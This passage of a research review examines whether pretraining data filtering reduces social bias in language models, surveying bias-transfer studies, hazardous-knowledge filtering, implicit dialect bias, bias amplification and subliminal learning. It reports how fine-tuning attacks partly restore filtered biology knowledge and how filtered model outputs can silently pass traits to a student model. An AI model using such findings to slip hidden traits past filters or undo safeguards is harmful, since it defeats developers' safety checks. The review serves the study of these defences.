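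Jin and colleagues and Steed and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues use "upstream" to mean fine-tuning on a labelled task, with a penalty aimed at the associations a model might exploit in the final task. This is very different from deleting toxic web pages before pretraining. They also concede that their method is less effective than debiasing on the final task, and they recommend it mainly because one developer can do the work for many others.

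### When a prompt replaces fine-tuning

Many developers now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Without a large task dataset to introduce or override biases, the pretrained model's associations should matter more.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The researchers used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either occupation. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this once by letting the model continue the text and once by giving it a multiple-choice question.

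Across occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a question-answering test covering other traits, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), found that the gender correlations stayed at 0.92 or above even when the researchers prompted the models for gender equality or for misogyny.

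These figures are easy to overinterpret because a correlation compares the pattern of the gaps and ignores their size. If three occupations have gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points and a prompt reduces them to 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is 1 even though the bias has halved. Something similar happened with Llama 3. In the table, average bias is the mean size of the gap across occupations, in percentage points.

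| Model and set-up | Average bias | Correlation with text continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, text continuation | 36.9 | |
| 8B, plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| 8B, question after 100 counter-stereotypical examples | 15.1 | 0.91 |
| 70B, text continuation | 22.0 | |
| 70B, plain question | 9.9 | 0.94 |

Simply asking the 70B model a question removed more than half of its bias, and the correlation was still 0.94. What carried over was which occupations leaned male and which leaned female, much more than how far they leaned. (The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.94 after Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies, but they also describe the size of that bias as roughly stable.)

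The two measurements were also very similar because they used the same sentences and the same parameters. Most of the models had already gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. To check whether this mattered, Sivakumar and colleagues compared the biases of Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 in Mistral but only from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon.

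Sivakumar and colleagues found that a model's stereotypes reappear when somebody prompts it, which is now a common way to build systems. They make no causal claim, and their design couldn't show that a developer who reduced the stereotypes beforehand would get fairer answers, since something else could produce the bias in both measurements. Steed and colleagues used a stronger design, in which they did intervene, and found almost no effect. However, they tested an older way of building systems, in which a small model learns from a large labelled dataset.

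### Lowering upstream bias in newer models

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tried to remove stereotypes from three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" equal probability when answering questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", and added a loss term to preserve its behaviour on neutral prompts. They then fine-tuned the models, without further correction, to predict income, employment or credit risk from personal records written as text.

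Upstream bias in the table is the average difference between the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and its opposite. The other columns show how much the fine-tuned classifiers' error rates differed between men and women.

| Model | Upstream bias | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| Gemma | 0.61 → 0.09 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
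| Phi | 0.42 → 0.03 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 |

Across all three tasks and three measures of fairness, 23 of 27 comparisons improved, and accuracy did not change significantly. This is the best evidence here that upstream bias causes some of the downstream bias in current kinds of model. But removing 85% to 93% of the upstream bias cut the disparities in the table by only 4% to 11%. On the credit task, which had the smallest dataset, Llama's disparity in error rates rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

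Arzaghi and colleagues found similar results when they kept the language model frozen and trained a simple classifier on its output. Adding gender-swapped records often reduced disparities further, especially on the employment task. This fits the idea that bias has two separate sources, each needing its own correction.

A filter might do worse than this, because Arzaghi and colleagues targeted one stereotype in questions about money and work that closely resemble the final tasks, whereas a toxicity filter removes insults and leaves polite stereotypes in place. But their training may have changed the model's answers more than its underlying associations, and a model pretrained on better data might never form those associations. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

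### How weakly the two kinds of measure agree

Developers mostly can't compare filters by testing only the pretrained models, because upstream scores don't predict downstream bias well. A correlation of 0.43 means that upstream bias accounts for about 18% of the variation in downstream bias between occupations, and one of 0.59 means about 35%. Even that modest link largely disappeared once Steed and colleagues took the fine-tuning data into account.

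Comparing models by their upstream bias is also an unreliable way to predict which will be fairer downstream. Of the three models that Arzaghi and colleagues tested, Phi started with the least upstream bias but had the largest disparities on the income and employment tasks. Three models are too few to prove much, but this result is consistent with the earlier finding that short tests identified the least biased model no more often than chance.

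Part of the problem is that the measures concern different things. The probability of "she is a surgeon" reflects a single association, while a classifier's errors on biographies depend on thousands of words and on who wrote them. Sivakumar and colleagues note that earlier studies of the relationship between bias in pretrained models and bias in finished systems contradicted one another, which some researchers blamed on mismatched measures and noisy test data. They got much higher correlations by using the same sentences and the same measure for both. But a test of the pretrained model that closely copies the final task gives a developer little information about other tasks, and the model may have thousands of uses.

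### Tracing bias from pretraining to post-training

Several recent studies follow bias through the stages of training. The most extensive, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested more than 780 saved versions of models, mostly from the open OLMo 2 and Pythia families. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language. They then levelled off, and post-training changed them little overall. The models also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the pretraining corpus.

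Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training changes how a model represents a stereotype. They scrambled the word for the social group in each test sentence, then restored one internal activation at a time and measured how much of the preference for the stereotype came back. Activations copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained model restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activations did, so post-training had apparently left the stereotype's representation in place.

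*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) provides similar evidence. Parameter changes designed to debias pretrained versions of Llama and Mistral also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. The paper concludes from this that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased. The experiment doesn't show that, because it added the changes after instruction tuning and didn't test whether they would last through that tuning.

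Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, and the pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. But the groups overlapped considerably. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Few of the 32 biases concern social groups. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so their pretraining groups differ in more than the corpus.

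A model's writing can change more than its stereotype scores suggest. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If women made up 30% of the pretrained model's engineers and 1% of its carpenters, multiplying the odds by 3.1 would raise their share to 57% among engineers but only 3% among carpenters.

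Post-training therefore changed the overall gender balance a great deal but left the order of the occupations largely unchanged, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters the least. The counts in the fine-tuning data don't explain the shift, since female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues also found that post-training made stories about men more varied in content, but did much less for stories about women when the prompt specified the character's gender.

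The pretraining data does affect such behaviour. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traces links between gender and occupation from a pretraining corpus to a model's output and reports that the model amplified the imbalance. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary of that work, instruction tuning partly corrected how often each gender appeared but preserved the occupational stereotypes.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their comparison of 25 pretraining recipes suggests that this is difficult. The models had a billion parameters each and differed only in their data. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to the ideal of 50 on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by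 1.9 for another.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, and the CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the rise of 3.7 is barely distinguishable from chance and the fall of 1.9 is not distinguishable from it. For stereotypes about physical appearance, changing the seed shifted the score by up to 19 points.

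### The missing experiment

None of these studies pretrained a large model on filtered data and measured whether the finished system was fairer. Longpre and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned models that had been pretrained on filtered data, but tested how well the models recognised toxic text, not whether errors differed between groups. Itzhak and colleagues describe the obvious experiment, pretraining copies of one model on different corpora and fine-tuning them all on identical data, but dismiss it as too costly.

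A convincing test would need at least four corpora: the raw text, the same text after a toxicity filter, the raw text with an equal amount removed at random, and a version with balanced descriptions of social groups. The models trained on these corpora would all go through the same post-training. Researchers would then adapt each model both by prompting and by fine-tuning, using ordinary task data in one fine-tuning condition and balanced data in the other. Without that last comparison, a filter could look useless because the task data put the bias back. The results should report the size of the gaps between groups, since correlations don't show it. Each corpus would also need several runs because of the random variation that Yahia and colleagues found.

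A smaller test is practical now because the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues compared already exist and differ only in their pretraining data. Somebody could fine-tune all of them on the biographies, prompt them with the WinoBias questions and see whether the recipes with lower stereotype scores also produce smaller gaps. Those recipes vary sources and quality filters rather than toxicity filters, so the test would provide little evidence about removing abuse in particular. But it would show whether differences in pretraining data as large as those developers choose between are still detectable in the finished system.

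## Which harms data removal can and cannot reach

Toxicity filters make models less abusive, but no experiment has shown that they make finished systems much fairer. Filters aimed at dangerous scientific knowledge have worked better. When researchers removed text about certain areas of biology from the training data, the models did badly on tests of that biology, and they still did worse than an unfiltered model after a lot of further training on the subject. Whether a filter could work as well on bias depends on how each kind of harm gets into a model.

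### Knowledge and tendencies

A model can learn a laboratory procedure only from text that describes it. Few documents do, and most of those use technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. Suppose 2,000 documents describe a procedure and a model must train on about 1,000 of them to learn it. A filter that removes 95% of them leaves 100, too few for the model to learn the procedure.

A tendency is a way of behaving, such as insulting people or assuming that surgeons are men, and it requires no precise information. A model can learn to expect male surgeons from any large set of sentences in which most surgeons are called "he", so the balance of the sentences matters more than their number. Almost none of these sentences would look harmful to a reader.

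*Deep Ignorance* uses this distinction to explain some conflicting results. Its biology filter made models hard to tamper with, but Maini and colleagues' filter for harmful web pages made a model easier to attack, and Li and colleagues got better results by adding toxic text. The paper speculates that models sometimes need to see bad behaviour to avoid it, but that this applies only to tendencies, not to precise facts. It also reports further tests of Maini and colleagues' models, in which the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

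### Removing biology from the training data

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* used models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. To build a blocklist, the team had Llama 3.3 pick out about 6,000 technical terms from thousands of relevant papers. The stricter filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent such documents to a classifier in the last stage of training and kept the ones it approved. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

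A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer on its own.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
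|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models scored at about chance only when the answer options were hidden. With the options visible, they scored nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge.

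The more impressive result is that the filtered models partly resisted tampering. When the team fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the forbidden subject, the filtered ones improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when a harmful topic comes up. Its effect wore off quickly, even when they fine-tuned the model only on Wikipedia text.

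Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A filter therefore offers little protection if the model can search the web. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied information, but it failed when the team also fine-tuned them.

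The researchers also tried to misinform the models, not just leave them ignorant, by training them on false biology text written by Claude. This often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document, and the team removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on the hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

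$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. The effect is real but small, and two-thirds of the measured knowledge survived.

Chen and colleagues compared six detection methods on documents written by Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the team used the two together to filter real data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained on everything. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked best. Chen and colleagues think that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents. A classifier's score on a test set is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the data it filters.

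### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep knowledge of biology, which is closely related. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered either whole documents or single tokens. One token method left medical tokens in the input but gave them a weight of 0 in the loss, and the other also replaced them in the input with a placeholder.

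They measured success as a "compute slowdown", which is how many times less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as the filtered one. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam.

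When the largest models were fine-tuned on medical text, the one trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to match the unfiltered model as one treated with a standard unlearning method. That is a large advantage for a single safeguard, but the figure of 7,000 doesn't mean that an attacker would have to work 7,000 times as hard.

Token filtering removes less harmless text than document filtering because dangerous and harmless material often appear on the same page. One page in their data promotes a way of growing vegetables without soil and briefly mentions that it reduces the risk of *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter must either keep the medical words or remove the whole page. If 100 such pages each had 50 medical tokens and 950 others, a document filter that removed all 5,000 medical tokens would also remove 95,000 harmless ones, while a perfect token filter would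 remove none of the harmless ones. Real token classifiers make mistakes, but among models that predicted medical text equally badly, those trained with token filtering still predicted biology text better.

The experiment also helps explain why toxicity is different. Longpre and colleagues had found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it, yet Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could. Models filtered by token removal were even easier than the unfiltered model to train to refuse medical questions. The researchers think the filtered models only had to detect that the words were unfamiliar. The models struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease, neither of which they had been trained on. Models can't recognise abuse by its unfamiliar words, because it consists mostly of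 ordinary words that every model has seen in other contexts.

### Bias that a toxicity filter would pass

Ordinary words can also convey stereotypes. The review *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that in everyday language, words for women appear more often near words about nursing and family, and words for men more often near words about doctors. African American names appear with more negative words than European American names do. Many of these patterns also appear in children's books and in adults' speech to children, which no toxicity filter would remove.

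Even grammar can trigger prejudice in a language model. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speakers. For their version, they paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers inserted each tweet or translation in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each dialect, and no prompt in either test mentioned race.

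All 12 models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked African American English with negative traits. The older models' strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", words that white Americans and others had also chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951.

 When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive traits.

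The team then asked models to decide imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. The set-up is artificial, but it isolates the effect of the dialect. Tests with other dialects and with misspelt text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

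Hofmann and colleagues also describe the models' hidden stereotypes as worse than any researchers have recorded in people. That comparison is weaker because the survey participants described a named group, while the models judged the writers of tweets.

Post-training did little to reduce prejudice against the dialect. The traits that GPT-3 openly linked with African Americans averaged 0.22 on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable), compared with 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The traits linked with the dialect averaged −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, which was not a significant difference. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues argue that filtering and human feedback remove open racism because developers recognise it, and leave hidden racism in place. This is plausible, but they did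 not test it by training models with and without a filter.

### Models that pass the usual tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast for other groups. They published the work in a journal the next year as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 gave the unbiased answer to 98% of the ambiguous questions they took from BBQ. They then gave it and seven other models a list of words and two names or groups, and asked them to write one of the two next to each word. The score is

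$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1$$

where N counts pairings, a and b are the two groups, and X_a and X_b are the words stereotypically linked with each. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" five of seven arts subjects and "boy" five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

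Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed significant bias in word pairings for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In a second test, the models made decisions that sound harmless one at a time. For example, after writing profiles of a Black and a White candidate, GPT-4 had to choose which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretary job, and it tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. Bias in decisions was weaker than in word pairings, but it also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

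Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, offer an explanation for part of this. They found that post-training increased this kind of bias. When a word such as "black" was ambiguous, the post-trained models no longer represented race in their early layers, which probably meant that nothing triggered their training against racism. Nobody has tested whether filtering discussions of race out of the pretraining data has a similar effect, but it might if this explanation is right, because a model has to recognise race to avoid treating people differently on that basis.

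### How newer models do

Studies from 2026 find that the problem persists, although most of them tested models from one or two years earlier. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated African American English worse, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together, as they would when ranking job applicants. Fine-tuning Llama to give both versions the same rating reduced the gap for some traits, but the improvement was inconsistent when the model compared the tweets side by side.

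*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tests the most recent models on a Dutch street language with roots in several immigrant communities. All seven models linked its words with the names of people from migrant backgrounds, and the effect was strongest in larger and newer models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. Part of this may just reflect knowledge, since a model can't stereotype a word's users unless it has learned who they are. The bias shrank but did not disappear when the researchers counted only the words each model understood.

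In both studies, naming the dialect made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named the racial group, so it isn't safe to assume that post-training always hides prejudice when the group is named.

Models show similar bias against other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which covers medical settings, reports that 66.4% of valid decisions followed a discriminatory pattern. When asked which of two patients would follow medical advice, ChatGPT-4o chose John, who was White, over Marcus, who was Black, although it had no evidence about either.

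There are two reasons to interpret the tests above cautiously. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that a model can hold an association without acting on it, particularly when the prompt gives better evidence. Most of the tests give no such evidence, so they show what a model does when a stereotype is the only information it has. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of this bias shrinks when models reason before they answer, which many current models do by default.

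### How a model exaggerates a skew

GPT-4's perfect split of "black" and "white" is more extreme than people's results on similar tests, according to Bai and colleagues. Even a model that has learned its data's proportions exactly can end up more skewed than the data, which researchers call bias amplification.

Suppose 70% of the nurses in a corpus are women and a model gives "she" a probability of 0.7. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, 70% of its nurses will be women. But developers often make a model favour likely words, using a setting called temperature. At temperature T, a choice between two words with probabilities p and 1 − p becomes

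$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the likelier word's probability rises from 70% to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always picks the likelier word, so it describes every nurse as a woman.

| Women among nurses in the data | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likelier word |
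|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

This limits what a partial clean-up can do. If a filter cut the share of women among nurses in the data from 70% to 60%, a model at temperature 0.5 would still make 69% of its nurses women, and a model that always picks the more likely word would still make all of them women. Tests that force a choice between two groups can likewise turn a slight but consistent preference into a score of 1. The word test also can't prove amplification in GPT-4, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how skewed its training data was.

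Amplification can also happen earlier. A classifier that uses gender to settle unclear cases makes the minority gender in each occupation look even smaller. Filtering can also introduce skew, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case where filtering failed even though the data contained no visible trace of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model is fine-tuned on the remaining answers, without the instruction. After fine-tuning, the student answers "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

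The usual explanation is that the two models start with the same parameters. Whatever gives the teacher its preference for cats also slightly changes which numbers it generates. Training the student on those numbers tends to change its parameters in the same direction, so it develops the preference too. A model that started from different parameters would associate the numbers with something else. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases.

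In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail. They counted the runs in which a student's preference rose above every control model's, and measured the rise in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
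| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared parameters are therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually small without them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern for a skill. When the student was a copy of the teacher model, training it on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised its letter-counting score from about 27% to 59.8%. The same training had no effect on a student from a different model family.

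The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, and only for some sizes of add-on. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they fine-tuned all of a small model's parameters, so the dependence on LoRA is in dispute. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues dispute part of this, because they found that in one family of models, random numbers with the same overall frequencies as the teacher's kept 40% to 92% of the effect.

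None of these experiments transferred a social bias, and people wrote most of the text that models learn stereotypes from, so subliminal learning can't explain where those stereotypes came from. Subliminal learning matters more when developers train a model on another model's text, as they increasingly do. A developer who has a biased model rewrite toxic pages, then checks the results with a toxicity classifier, could still pass on the bias if the new model is closely related to the rewriter. Using a rewriter from a different model family makes this less likely, but ordinary prose can carry a preference in other ways. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered text.

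### Does the success with knowledge carry over?

The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked because about 6,000 technical terms were enough to find most of the relevant documents, and because a model can't work out the details of a virus from the rest of the web. A list of technical terms wouldn't find most of the documents that imply nurses are women, and a model could pick up that belief from the documents that remained, so the biology results don't show that a filter could remove bias. The failures with bias also don't count against filtering dangerous knowledge, where a developer can accept losing one document in twelve.

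The boundary between the two is not sharp, however. Some prejudice depends on particular information, such as the names, dates and invented events in a conspiracy theory about a religious minority, or the hidden meaning of a coded insult. A filter might keep this information out of a model much as it keeps out virology, although none of these studies tested that. Trhlik and colleagues also found that removing toxic sentences lowered stereotype scores in tiny models, so open abuse seems to contribute to the bias. Conversely, some dangerous abilities, such as persuading people, may draw on material spread as widely through the training data as any stereotype.

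Rathi and Radford are more hopeful and expect their results to extend to "fuzzy" characteristics of a model's personality, but they tested only medicine. They found that even a few wrong labels made token filtering much less effective. People disagree far more about what counts as a stereotype than about what counts as medicine.

### What a stereotype filter would have to remove

Defenders of filtering would be partly right to reply that toxicity classifiers were never designed to find stereotypes, and that a capable language model could find them. Such a model could recognise the claim that "women are no good at maths" however politely it was phrased. The classifiers that Majumdar and colleagues tested already catch many such sentences, but they also produce many false alarms.

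But consider "The surgeon put down his scalpel." It is a harmless sentence and probably a true one. The stereotype exists only in the proportion of such sentences across the corpus, so even a perfect reader who sees one page at a time has no reason to remove it. The filter would have to start from the totals and delete harmless text until they balanced. If a share p of the mentions of surgeons are male, where p is more than half, it would have to delete

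$$p-(1-p) = 2p-1$$

of all the mentions. With 90% men, that is 80% of everything the corpus says about surgeons. Unequal mention of groups is just as expensive to fix. Women made up 21.5% of the named people in Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample of the web, so equal numbers would require deleting 57% of all mentions, every one of them a mention of a man.

Token filtering could reduce how much useful information is lost. A developer could keep the sentence and give only the word "his" a weight of 0, so that the model learns about scalpels but not the surgeon's gender. No study in this report has tried this. The model might still infer the gender from first names or from a mention of the surgeon's wife. Masking those words as well, for every group and every occupation, would leave the model with little to learn about people.

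Dialect prejudice is even harder to filter out. Hofmann and colleagues mention one source that a good classifier might find: writing that mocks African American English. Much of the rest may come from who speaks the dialect in films, news reports and song lyrics, and in what circumstances. Deleting that material would also delete much of what the model knows about the dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A fairer picture would need more text in which its speakers are also psychologists and professors, and a filter can't add text that the corpus doesn't have.
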